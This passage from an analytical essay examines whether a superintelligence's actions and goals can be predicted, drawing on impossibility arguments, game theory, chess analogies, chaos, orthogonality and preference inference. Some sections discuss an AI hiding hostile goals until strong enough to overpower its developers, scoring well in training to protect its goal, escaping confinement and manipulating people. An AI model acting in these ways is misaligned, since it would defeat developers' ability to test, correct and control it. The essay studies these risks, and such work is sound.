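1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If there were a safety predictor for a sufficiently intelligent agent, the agent could use it to predict with certainty the results of those deliberations that affect whether it does harm.
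3. So there can be no safety predictor for such an agent.

They use "predicting a deliberation" to mean knowing its result before starting it. They don't deny that an observer who knew enough about a man's brain might work out whether he will choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner. But if the man tried to work it out from his own brain states, the calculation would take him much longer than choosing. He has to consider his reasons to find out what he will choose.

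Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer no proof of premise 1 and defend it as intuitively plausible. Turing's construction gives it some support, because an agent that looks up a forecast of its own choice and then does the opposite will falsify any forecast. But few agents have a policy of defying forecasts, and the premise is much less plausible for some decisions than for others. An agent that strikes out every plan of a certain kind before comparing the rest can be certain that it won't choose a plan of that kind, even though it doesn't know which of the others it will choose. They could reply that this agent isn't really deliberating about the plans it strikes out. That may be so, but a builder would still want such an agent, and they give no reason why a highly intelligent one couldn't work this way.

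They support premise 2 with three further claims: that a safety predictor would reveal the results of the relevant deliberations, that a sufficiently intelligent agent can use any mechanism sufficiently simpler than itself, and that a safety predictor must be simpler than the system it is for. The third claim conflates two meanings of "simple", since a short program can take a very long time to run. If a predictor needs a month to work out what the agent will decide in a second, the agent can use it but will save no time. It would still be useful to developers willing to wait a month before switching the agent on.

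Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a predictor that is more complex than the agent. They object that it might be intelligent enough to need its own safety predictor, which would then need another. A complex predictor without general intelligence would avoid this regress, but they know of no reason to think that one exists. They also consider an agent that cannot run its own safety predictor or doesn't know its own code. They say nobody knows how to make something that can learn almost anything but lacks that ability or knowledge. Developers can at least try to prevent a model from accessing its own inner workings, although a superintelligence might gain access anyway.

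The most important way to avoid the argument's conclusion is to give up certainty. If a safety predictor only has to give probabilities, the agent could use it only to learn what it will probably decide. The argument would then need a stronger premise 1, that no intelligent system can predict its own decisions even with high probability. The two philosophers agree that this is false, since people make such predictions all the time. For example, someone can be fairly sure they won't have ice cream for dinner without thinking about it. They conclude that provably safe AI seems impossible but that their argument does not cover probabilistic forecasts. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives a mathematical model of such self-knowledge. Its idealised agent has consistent beliefs about its own policy because it uses reflective oracles,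 which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still distrust probabilities when human survival is at stake. They want a forecast with a proven margin of error, and they see no way to get one for the systems most likely to reach general intelligence. This is a serious practical objection. They also appeal to the good regulator theorem, a 1970 result that they take to mean that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. On that reading, a controller for a superintelligence would be about as complex as the superintelligence, and perhaps as dangerous. But as Brcic and Yampolskiy point out, the theorem covers only optimal regulators, and a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. A simple thermostat, for example, keeps a room comfortable without containing anything like a model of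 the house.

Their essay also argues that one can't avoid the problem by relying on an AI's goals, because identifying those goals already requires predicting its behaviour.

### Rational players who cannot learn to predict each other

An agent can be unpredictable without being smarter than the person trying to predict it. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), by the statistician Dean Foster and the economist Peyton Young, proves a theorem to this effect. Its example is matching pennies, a game in which two players, A and B, each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same moment. A wins if the pennies match, and B wins if they don't. When the prize is always a dollar, each player's best strategy is to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. Neither can then predict the other's next move, but each correctly predicts the probabilities.

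Foster and Young then change the prizes. B buys A an ice cream cone if both play heads and a milk shake if both play tails. If they differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips, depending on who played what. Each player knows how much he or she values these things but not how much the other does. They play once a day, and for simplicity neither thinks beyond today's game. The argument then goes as follows:

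1. Each player uses the history of play to estimate the probability that the other will play heads today.
2. A rational player chooses at random only if, given that estimate, heads and tails are worth exactly the same. Otherwise the player picks the better one for sure.
3. After any number of days there are only finitely many possible histories, and so only finitely many estimates a player could have reached. A player's tastes could take any value in a continuous range. The chance that they make heads and tails exactly equal is therefore zero.
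4. So both players pick a side for sure. If each predicted the other's choice even approximately, the one about to lose would switch.
5. So on any given day at least one of them is making a bad prediction.

Suppose, for example, that B thinks A will play heads with probability 0.127. B will choose at random only if her tastes satisfy this equation exactly:

0.127 × u(buy cone) + 0.873 × u(eat chips) = 0.127 × u(drink coke) + 0.873 × u(buy shake)

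Here u is the value B places on each result. The left side is the value of playing heads, and the right side is the value of playing tails. Her tastes give no reason to expect the two sides to be equal.

The full theorem also covers players who care about the future. It applies to two-player games with finitely many moves in which one side's gain is the other's loss and in every equilibrium both players choose at random among all their moves. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own.) Before play begins, small random amounts drawn once from a continuous range alter the payoffs, and each player sees only their own. Both players are perfectly rational, and they learn about each other only by watching what the other does. Foster and Young count a player as learning to predict if the average squared error of the player's forecasts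 shrinks to zero as the game goes on. Under these conditions, if the range of the random amounts is small enough, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) makes a related point using rock-paper-scissors, where the payoffs are known. If both players want to win and each can predict the other better than chance, each would change moves in response to the other's prediction, which produces a version of the liar paradox. If each tries to predict the other by simulating the other's reasoning, the first player's simulation of the second contains a simulation of the first, which contains another of the second, and so on without end.

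Prediction fails in these games because the players' interests conflict and each player adapts to the other. Foster and Young's players are equally rational, so their theorem doesn't cover a gap in intelligence. It also doesn't rule out a superintelligence learning to predict us, because people aren't perfectly rational. An onlooker is better placed than the players. Foster and Young note that an observer may find regularities in average play, and under some simple learning rules the long-run frequencies of heads and tails approach the equilibrium, though the players still fail to predict each other from day to day.

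Other assumptions give more hopeful results even for the players. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that rational players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule will learn to predict each other if those beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives some nonzero probability to the other's actual strategy. This condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose that each player in the penny game believes the other is tossing a coin with some unknown bias. The best response to that belief is nearly always to pick one side every time, so neither is tossing a coin and both are wrong. Norman (2022), in *The possibility of Bayesian learning in repeated games*, showed that play can settle into an equilibrium if the players are able to learn optimal play, even if they can't learn every possible way of playing, and that this weaker requirement can be met in many games.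 *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* constructs a large class of strategies that satisfies the original condition, again using reflective oracles.

The conditions of Foster and Young's theorem differ from AI developers' situation in two ways. Developers can test copies of a system and inspect its workings, whereas the players in the theorem see only each other's moves. Also, a system that gained nothing by surprising its developers would have no reason to make their forecasts wrong. The theorem is most relevant to a superintelligence in conflict with people. If it could see how people responded to their forecasts, it could change its plans, and each new forecast might be out of date as soon as they acted on it.

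### Processes that nobody can shortcut

Yampolskiy also cites the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which doesn't depend on intelligence or conflict. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no quicker way to find out what it will do than to run it. To know its state after a million steps, one has to work through all million. If a superintelligence's thinking were irreducible, no shortcut would reveal its exact result, but a predictor with a faster computer could still run a copy and get the answer first.

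Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a long row is either 0 or 1, and at every step a fixed rule sets its new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, and some produce patterns that look random. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether one could predict these patterns at a coarser scale. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, threw away some of the detail inside each block, and looked for a new rule that worked on the blocks alone. The new rule counted only if running the original automaton and then converting the result to blocks gave the same answer as converting the starting row to blocks and then running the new rule.

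They found coarser versions of 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces a pattern that looks random. If one divides its row into blocks of three cells and records only whether all three are 1, the blocks follow rule 128, which soon settles into a steady state. One can therefore predict the shrinking of large solid patches of 1s without calculating the pattern around them.

This is weaker evidence against irreducibility than it may seem, since nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110, which can imitate any Turing machine, was the only one of the 256 rules for which Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of such a proof. They found a predictable coarse version of rule 110, but it is trivial. The sequence 01010 can appear in the starting row, but the rule never produces it, so if one records only whether each block of five cells reads 01010, the answer is always no after the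 start. They also described an irreducible automaton with a less trivial predictable side, but they built it by running rules 110 and 128 side by side in the same cells, and got the predictable side by ignoring rule 110.

Even the trivial case shows that a process can have features we can know in advance when there is no shortcut to predicting its details. But those features may not be the ones people care about. Israeli and Goldenfeld had to search for a way to blur each rule, and for sixteen rules they found none. For an AI, the most important coarse question is usually whether it will reach its goal, and being confident about the answer requires knowing something about the agent.

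## Predicting the result without predicting the moves

In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that an onlooker can expect an agent to succeed without knowing which moves it will make. He imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. In any position he can only look for the best move himself, so he would make the same guess for either player. His belief that Kasparov is better still has content, because it predicts that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions that are wins for Kasparov. A draw or a loss would count against the belief, and the more probability he puts on a win, the better he thinks Kasparov is.

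In his other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't tell which way the car will turn at each junction, but he is confident that it will reach the airport. His confidence doesn't depend on where they set out or which roads they take. An astronomer, by contrast, has to work forward from a planet's current position to predict where it will be next year. The passenger does need to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get him there.

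Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty, which means being unsure of a capable agent's actions but confident of their result. Some readers of the essay thought this unremarkable. One pointed out that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, but everyone knows it will end in the hole at the bottom. Another replied that the odds of the ball going left or right at each bumper are enough to show that it will get there. The onlooker's odds on each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to predict that he will win, because she also has to know that he is trying to.

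A third reader compared the driver to a thermostat. A thermostat set to 20°C will keep the room near 20°C, but nobody can say when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. Similarly, the driver's turns depend on the roads and the traffic, but he chooses each one to get closer to the airport. But we know exactly how a thermostat works, whereas most of us know that Kasparov wins only from his record.

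Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, still relied on this idea in 2025, when they published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the book's companion website, uses the chess program Stockfish 17 as its example. Yudkowsky and Soares could not predict the moves it would play against them, but they could easily predict that it would win. They say the same of AIs that act in the world.

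### Two players with the same odds

A thought experiment on Arbital shows how an observer can know something about a chess game's result that her forecasts of the moves don't capture. She watches a strong chess program and assigns a probability to each possible move before the program plays. She is a weak player, but her probabilities are calibrated, meaning that moves she gives 10 per cent happen about one time in ten. Calibration takes no skill, since in a position with 20 legal moves she could give each one 5 per cent. A second, hypothetical player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to her probabilities. In any given position, her forecast is the same for both players.

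Suppose that she usually gives 12 per cent in total to moves that look bad to her. If she is calibrated, the strong program will make such moves about five times in 40, but nearly always because they work for reasons she has missed. RandomBlue makes them just as often, whether they work or not. If five out of six of its bad-looking moves really are bad, a tenth of all its moves are blunders. The chance that it gets through 40 moves without a blunder is then

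0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015

or about 1.5 per cent. On average it will blunder four times in those 40 moves. So although her move forecasts are identical, she should expect to lose to the program and beat RandomBlue. She is also a better player than RandomBlue, which has only her own knowledge of chess, because she always plays the best move she can see.

The size of the effect depends on how often her odds make RandomBlue blunder. If only 2 per cent of its moves were blunders, it would play 40 moves without a blunder in about 45 per cent of games. If her odds perfectly matched how the program really plays, RandomBlue would play as well as the program, but odds can be calibrated and still be much less informative than that.

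In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built a real player of a similar kind. They trained neural networks to predict the next move in online chess games between people rated no higher than a chosen level. They proved that a network that drew its moves from the players' exact average odds of making each move could not outperform the best of those players, because its expected score would be the average of theirs. They then lowered the "temperature", which makes the most likely moves even more likely. With the temperature close to zero, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 played at about 1500. The networks had not been trained further, but they stopped making most of the unusual blunders that individual players make. A network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. The experiment shows how much drawing moves from the odds can weaken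 play, but it does not directly test forecasts about a stronger player, because all of the networks imitated weak players.

RandomBlue's games would also soon diverge from the program's, since a blunder leads to positions that the program would never have reached. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) describes a similar problem with networks trained to copy the choices of a program that searches ahead. These networks play without searching, so they are weaker and end up in different kinds of positions from those in their training games.

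### Why the same odds can mean different results

An observer can give two players the same odds for each move and still expect different results, though this may seem inconsistent. A perfect reasoner could multiply the odds of successive moves to find the probability of every possible game, then add up the probabilities of the games that end in a win. If the odds were the same in every position, the totals would be the same too. But the observer can't do this calculation because there are far too many possible games. She has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has, because the reasoning is too long to carry out. She knows the rules of chess, and they determine whether a move is good, but she can't work out the answer.

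The simplest case is a position with two moves, A and B. She knows that one wins and the other loses, but not which. She gives the program a 50 per cent chance of playing A only because she thinks A is equally likely to win or lose. The program will win either way. RandomBlue also has a 50 per cent chance of playing A, but it wins only half the time, because its choice doesn't depend on which move is better. If she studied the position until she saw that A wins, she would be certain that the program would play A. RandomBlue, drawing from her new odds, would play A too. The two players therefore differ only while she doesn't know which move wins.

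For the same reason, a surprising move should worry her if the strong program made it and encourage her if RandomBlue did. Suppose her opponent gives up its queen for no obvious reason, and she thinks there is a 3 per cent chance that the sacrifice works. If RandomBlue made the move, the chance is still 3 per cent, and she can expect a quick win. If the strong program made it, the sacrifice almost certainly works. As Arbital explains, the program must have rated this move above all the others, including the one she thought best. She may have overrated that one, but a move she thought so unlikely to work could hardly have beaten all of them unless it was much better than it looked. Yudkowsky and Soares write on the If Anyone Builds It site that the weaker player learns something new from such a move about the consequences of rules she already knew. They were surprised to find that this was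 not a standard idea in computer science.

### When the result is not predictable after all

This kind of forecast requires knowing the agent's goal, having good evidence that it is better than its opponents at the task, and knowing that it can influence the result. How anyone could know a superintelligence's goal is a separate problem. Knowing that an agent is skilled doesn't help a forecaster who is wrong about its goal. If Kasparov had secretly agreed to lose to Mr G, he would have used his skill to make the loss convincing, and a forecast that he would win would have been wrong.

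For chess programs, the evidence of superiority is excellent. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, gives the best engines ratings above 3600, while the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. In the Elo system, which chess uses for ratings, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A difference of 718 points gives 0.984, so the engine should score about 98 points in a hundred games.

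That calculation assumes that ratings mean the same thing for people and machines. Miłosz and colleagues cite a network with a rating of 2895 from fast online games against people but only 2299 from a tournament against other programs. A rating is evidence of how well a player does against opponents like those it has faced, but much weaker evidence of how it would do against an opponent who sets out to find its weaknesses. People have found serious weaknesses in Go programs that beat every human in ordinary play.

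Sometimes even perfect play can't change the result. A game of noughts and crosses between competent players ends in a draw, however clever one of them is. In the LessWrong discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a reader pointed out that no intelligence could beat an average Go player by playing Go moves if he began with enough extra stones on the board. Another reader replied that people who aren't worried about AI are giving it as many starting advantages as they can.

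Intelligence can also fail to help because a problem gives no clues. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes problems whose solution is like a single peak on a perfectly flat plain, where nothing shows which way to go. Guessing a long random password is like this, since a guess with one wrong character fails in the same way as a guess with twenty wrong ones. A superintelligence might guess no better than we would, though it might persuade the owner to tell it the password.

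### What chaos rules out

In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* quotes an estimate that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. If somebody knew the position to within a tenth of a billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom, the uncertainty after 12 bounces would be 5¹² times as large, or more than two centimetres, nearly the width of the ball. A measurement five times as precise would make only one more bounce predictable.

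Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, argue that chaos limits what any intelligence can do. They say that after about ten days, detailed weather simulations give worse forecasts than guesses based on the local historical record. More intelligence might improve the forecasts a little or reveal new statistical patterns, but it couldn't recover the information that chaos has destroyed.

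The limit on prediction is real, but several readers objected that it doesn't rule out control. *You can't predict a game of pinball* acknowledges that professionals score most of their points by avoiding the chaotic parts of the machine. They catch the ball with a flipper and send it up a ramp that returns it to the flippers. One reader said the best players can go for days without losing a ball and stop mainly because they are tired. He added that fast reactions can make up for poor predictions. For instance, the hot gas in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, but simple control systems can hold it in place by correcting it very quickly.

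Chaos does rule out a long plan that nobody can correct along the way. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives the example of an AI locked in a box that says something to its keeper, who then uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets. This starts a chain of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. No intelligence could plan such a chain. But an AI that could see what was happening and intervene again would not need to plan it all at the start.

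AI Impacts also suggests that chaos in the brain may protect people from manipulation. Even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second wherever the brain's activity was chaotic, so a superintelligence could not find the perfect thing to say by testing every sentence on a copy. This seems right, but a superintelligence may not need a copy to manipulate people, since confidence tricksters do it without one.

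*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also objects that the general argument from chaos would apply to humans. If planning requires prediction and the world is full of chaos, humans shouldn't be able to achieve much either, yet they do. To show that a superintelligence could do little more than we can, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth exploiting.

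### Options that nobody thought of

Someone can be confident that an agent will succeed without knowing what it will do along the way. Arbital calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we can't hold all of its possible strategies in our minds. In the weaker form, the agent finds an option that we missed but could have recognised as good. In the strong form, the option depends on facts we don't know, so we wouldn't expect it to work even if someone showed it to us in advance.

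Arbital's example of the strong form is a man trying to cool his house in the eleventh century. He might think of running river water over some of the surfaces. But if a time traveller gave him a drawing of an air conditioner, he would have no reason to think that it would cool anything, because he wouldn't know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure or how electricity could drive a compressor. Someone who hopes to keep a superintelligence safe by reading its plans might similarly fail to see why a plan would do harm.

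How likely this is depends on the domain. *Rich domain* defines a domain as rich, relative to our own intelligence, if we can't search it for all the best strategies and its known rules don't easily let us set firm limits on what is achievable. In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky describes logical chess, a universe that contains only the board and two players, with the rules of chess as its laws of physics. It has too many strategies for us to search, but the limits on what can happen are clear, so he doesn't count it as rich. In real chess, a player can also bribe or drug the opponent, or move a piece while the opponent isn't looking.

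*Strong uncontainability* gives two arguments for expecting a superintelligence to surprise us in this way. The first is that some domains are complicated and only partly understood. Human psychology is the main example, because the known ways of influencing people often came as a surprise. The second is that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen what people in the twentieth would be able to do, although both had the same kind of brain. It would be odd if ours were the first generation to know all the laws of nature that matter.

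The arguments on the other side start from domains we know well. We understand chemistry well enough to be sure that no chemical reagent will turn lead into gold, however clever the chemist. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar argument about energy. Its author suspects that any power source a superintelligence built would be one humans had at least considered, because we understand the physics so well. Our failure to find any aliens gives us weaker evidence, this time against an undiscovered technology for travelling faster than light, because such a technology would make that failure even harder to explain.

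These arguments are good, but their conclusions are easy to overstate. Chemistry can't turn lead into gold, for example, but it would be wrong to conclude that nothing can. Physicists at CERN have done it, in tiny amounts, by sending lead nuclei past one another at almost the speed of light. Similarly, *Strong uncontainability* leaves open how confident anyone could reasonably be of having confined an AI to a sealed computer with no rich channel to the outside, and whether the highest reasonable figure is nearer 20 or 80 per cent.

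### Chess has rules and a goal, and the world does not

An obvious objection to the Stockfish example is that in chess we know in advance what the program is trying to do and what it is allowed to do. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that chess has misled people about AI. Both players can see the whole board, and the rules are simple and certain, so a program can always improve with better algorithms and more computing power. Most important tasks, he writes, depend on knowledge that thinking alone can't supply. For example, Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials in his search for a good light-bulb filament. Lee suggested to Bostrom that any dangerous invention would need a lot of this slow trial and error. Bostrom replied that a smarter designer could choose designs that would work despite the uncertainty,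 as Lego bricks click together without anyone having to measure them.

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that intelligence becomes less valuable as plans get longer and involve more people. They expect AI to be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. They cite Swedish army tests in which men who later ran large companies had an average cognitive score of 6.7, while doctors averaged 7.4 but earned only a third as much. AI Impacts replies that executives may simply need other qualities as well, such as charisma. It also thinks the argument reduces the likely gap between humans and a superintelligence, but not to near zero. The Swedish averages differ by less than one point, so they are weak evidence about a mind far more intelligent than any doctor.

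MIRI partly answers the point about rules with the airport example. The passenger has no map and couldn't list the routes, but he can still predict where he will end up, because only the driver has to know the city. Yudkowsky, in distinguishing logical chess from real chess, adds that a player who isn't confined to the board has more ways to win. This is a good answer to the claim that the observer must know the rules, but it doesn't address Lee's objection that the AI might not know them either. To learn them, the AI might need years of experiments and a great deal of human help. Whether it would is an empirical question that the chess analogy can't settle.

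A superintelligence also has no track record, whereas we trust Stockfish because it has won so many games and the driver because people reach airports every day. Being smarter than us would not guarantee that it could get whatever it wanted, just as the best Go player can't overcome every handicap.

Yudkowsky and Soares say on the If Anyone Builds It site that smarter AIs are more likely to reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". This forecast is conditional on the AI's goal. The rules of chess specify the goal, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that the world does the same for an AI acting in it, so someone would have to find out what that AI's goal is.

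## How anyone could know what a superintelligence wants

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want.

There are three ways to predict something about what a superintelligence will want or do. First, if programmers can build an agent that stably pursues the goal they chose, anyone who knows what the programmers want can predict the agent's goal before it exists. Second, an AI made by copying a human brain in fine detail might start with that person's motives and keep some of them after upgrades had made it superintelligent, though Bostrom warns that the copying or the upgrades could corrupt them. Third, identifying means that would serve almost any goal can help predict some of what an agent will do, but not its final goal.

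In 1998 Bostrom largely assumed that builders would succeed in passing on their values to a superintelligence. By 2012 he no longer took this for granted, and said that people could predict an agent's goal from its design only if the designers were competent enough to give it the goal they intended.

### Why intelligence does not settle the goal

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. If high intelligence instead led to good goals by itself, as the young Yudkowsky thought it probably would, nobody would need the methods above.

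By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A program that finds the fastest route across a city is equally useful to the driver of an ambulance and the driver of a getaway car. In the same way, he argues, a mind with any amount of planning skill could use it to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

Bostrom gives several reasons why high intelligence might not lead a mind to discover moral truths and act on them. If the philosopher David Hume was right that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire, learning a moral truth would not change what the mind wanted. Even if Hume was wrong, the mind might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral truths. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit,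 who imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Even if this man is irrational, as Parfit thought, he could still be excellent at planning his life around the preference.

Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception is a reason to think that intelligence would make a superintelligence kind.

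However, the thesis is only about which minds are possible. It gives no reason to think that a sand-counting superintelligence is likely, and people who expect AI developers to produce benevolent systems can accept the thesis without changing their minds. Bostrom notes that it also doesn't show how easy it would be to give a superintelligence a particular goal, which depends on how people build it.

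### Whether training fixes the goal

MIRI argues that today's methods do not let builders choose an AI's goal or find out what it is. Engineers write a learning algorithm that adjusts a neural network until its outputs score well on the training tasks, but they don't write the finished system's goals. MIRI therefore describes modern AIs as "grown", not designed. The scores measure behaviour, so two networks that behave alike in training will score the same even if they behave that way for different reasons. MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, the problem of picking a goal that would be safe to give a powerful AI, from inner alignment, the problem of getting any particular goal into the AI. It considers inner alignment the more basic problem, because choosing a good goal doesn't help if developers can't give it to the AI.

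MIRI's main evidence is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, but people did not end up wanting to spread their genes as widely as possible. They want many other things that were once correlated with spreading genes. A taste for sugar and fat, for example, once led people to nourishing food but now leads them to junk food. Someone who knew only what natural selection rewards could hardly have guessed that humans would enjoy slapstick comedy or prefer their ice cream frozen. MIRI expects training to give AIs similar stand-ins for the goals that developers intended, and says that trying to name these in advance "seems hopeless".

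*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* similarly argues that behaviour leaves many features of a goal open. *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* goes further, arguing that a capable agent with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to score well in training, since training might change its goal if it scored poorly. Developers could then learn nothing about the goal from high scores, and training would not shape it. This is plausible for an agent that is already capable enough to reason this way, but earlier training might have given it decent goals before then. The essay answers that further training may change the network so much that its early goals won't last. The conclusion that the goals will be random depends on this conjecture about how training works.

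Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is the most prominent recent defender of the opposite view. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, quoted in the LessWrong post *On the Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from pretraining, the stage at which they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. He rejects the assumption that an AI must pursue a single narrow goal, and says that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complex. This is a loose version of Bostrom's inheritance route, with human writing in place of a human brain. If Amodei is right, we can predict a good deal about an AI's motives, because they will resemble ones that people already have.

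But Amodei also warned that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether our institutions were ready for it, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*.

Amodei's view exposes a weakness in the evolution analogy. Our ancestors evolved without access to a description of what natural selection favoured, while developers train AIs on a vast amount of text about what people value. MIRI replies that an AI could learn to pass an ethics test without caring about the answers. Yudkowsky and Soares accept, in *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier* on their book's website, that some drives loosely related to human concepts might survive in a superintelligence. But they think this would probably still end badly, because caring about people in exactly the right way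 is "a narrow target".

The two sides disagree less about what AIs will be like than they seem to. Amodei's objection to single narrow goals counts against the sand counter, but MIRI expects training to produce a jumble of motives, much as evolution did in humans. Humanlike motives include those of tyrants and fanatics as well as nurses. To forecast what a superintelligence would do, people would need to know which of its motives would prevail once it had far more power than any system they had tested.

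Readers of MIRI's essay argued about this on LessWrong. One defender of the essay compared developers to people raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn down their city. However slowly it grows, they can study it only while it is weak, and must then be right about how it will behave when it is strong. A critic answered that a difference between the test and the real thing is not enough reason to expect failure, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia, and that anyone predicting failure has to say which difference matters. The defender then supposed that two dozen things change when an AI becomes able to overpower its makers. If half of them gave some earlier sign and people anticipated half of the rest, six would still come as a surprise.

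The critic's demand is reasonable, and the figures in the reply are invented. But the critic also named one difference that would matter, which is that an AI already working against its developers would hide this until it was strong enough to win. Its good behaviour while weak would then be poor evidence of how it would behave later. How informative earlier tests are therefore depends partly on whether the AI has a hostile goal, which is what the tests were meant to find out.

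### Whether knowing the goal already requires prediction

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this kind of circle is unavoidable. An AI's utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the AI prefers it. They argue that proposing to learn this function instead of predicting the AI's behaviour begs the question, and they consider three possible meanings of the term.

A statement about what a system wants might be a summary of what the system tends to do. On this reading, rabbits want carrots in the sense that they tend to eat them. To know that an AI doesn't want to hurt people, one would already have to know that it doesn't tend to hurt them.

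A superintelligence might pick up its goal in training. Suppose developers train a robot to find the red square in a maze. They think it has learned to solve mazes, but it may have learned to like red floors, in which case it would cover the ground with red paint if it got hold of some. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that finding out which the robot has learned seems to require predicting what it will do.

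The last possibility is that engineers build the utility function directly into the system. The two philosophers grant that knowing the function would solve the prediction problem, but they object that such systems are a technological fantasy, because the most promising AIs have no built-in utility function beyond the error measure used to train them. This objection is about engineering rather than circularity, so it would no longer hold if someone found a way to build such a system.

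The other two readings are less circular than they look. A rabbit's past meals are evidence about its future ones, just as Kasparov's old games are evidence that he will try to win the next. Developers could also give the robot red paint in the laboratory, but they would have to think of paint first, and a superintelligence would have options that nobody had thought to test. So it matters how well an agent's behaviour in one setting predicts its behaviour in another.

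### What behaviour reveals about goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour doesn't reveal their goals. They describe a person by two things: a reward function R, which gives the value to that person of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skills and biases. If π is the behaviour, then

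p(R) = π

An observer who knows an agent's policy π has to work out both its planner p and its reward function R. Any reward function will fit, because the observer can suppose a planner that ignores R and always produces π.

The usual remedy is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. They found that the simplest explanations include some absurd ones:

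- The person values nothing, and the planner just produces π.
- The person values doing exactly what they do at each moment, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person hates doing exactly what they do at each moment, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any sensible explanation of an agent's behaviour has a mirror image that is about equally simple. If every value in the reward function R is reversed and the planner aims for the worst result instead of the best, the behaviour stays the same. For example, a grandmaster who wants to win behaves exactly like one who wants to lose but always chooses the worst move for that goal. More observations wouldn't help distinguish the two, because the proof already gives the observer the agent's full policy, π. People do judge each other's goals, often in the same way, so Armstrong and Mindermann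 conclude that they must share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, which can't be derived from observation alone.

Their paper is about humans, whose irrationality is hard to measure. A superintelligence should be easier in one respect, since assuming that it is good at getting what it wants rules out the case of the grandmaster who is trying to lose. But that assumption doesn't rule out an agent that only wants to do exactly what it does, because such an agent always succeeds. In 2016 Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that watching a perfectly rational agent in every possible kind of environment can remove such ambiguities. Developers can't do that with a superintelligence. One environment that matters is a world in which it could really take control, and MIRI points out that nobody can safely run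 that test. MIRI compares tests in toy settings to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to judge whether they would abuse great power.

The observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof can predict everything the person will do without knowing their goal. Not knowing the goal is a problem only for a forecaster who has to extrapolate from part of an agent's behaviour.

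### A known goal and unknown beliefs

Even a forecaster who knows an AI's goal may be unable to predict its decisions in new conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out exactly how much an observer can infer about these decisions. They assume that the AI acts as if it has an internal model of cause and effect and picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. At first they also assume that the observer can see what the AI is trying to maximise.

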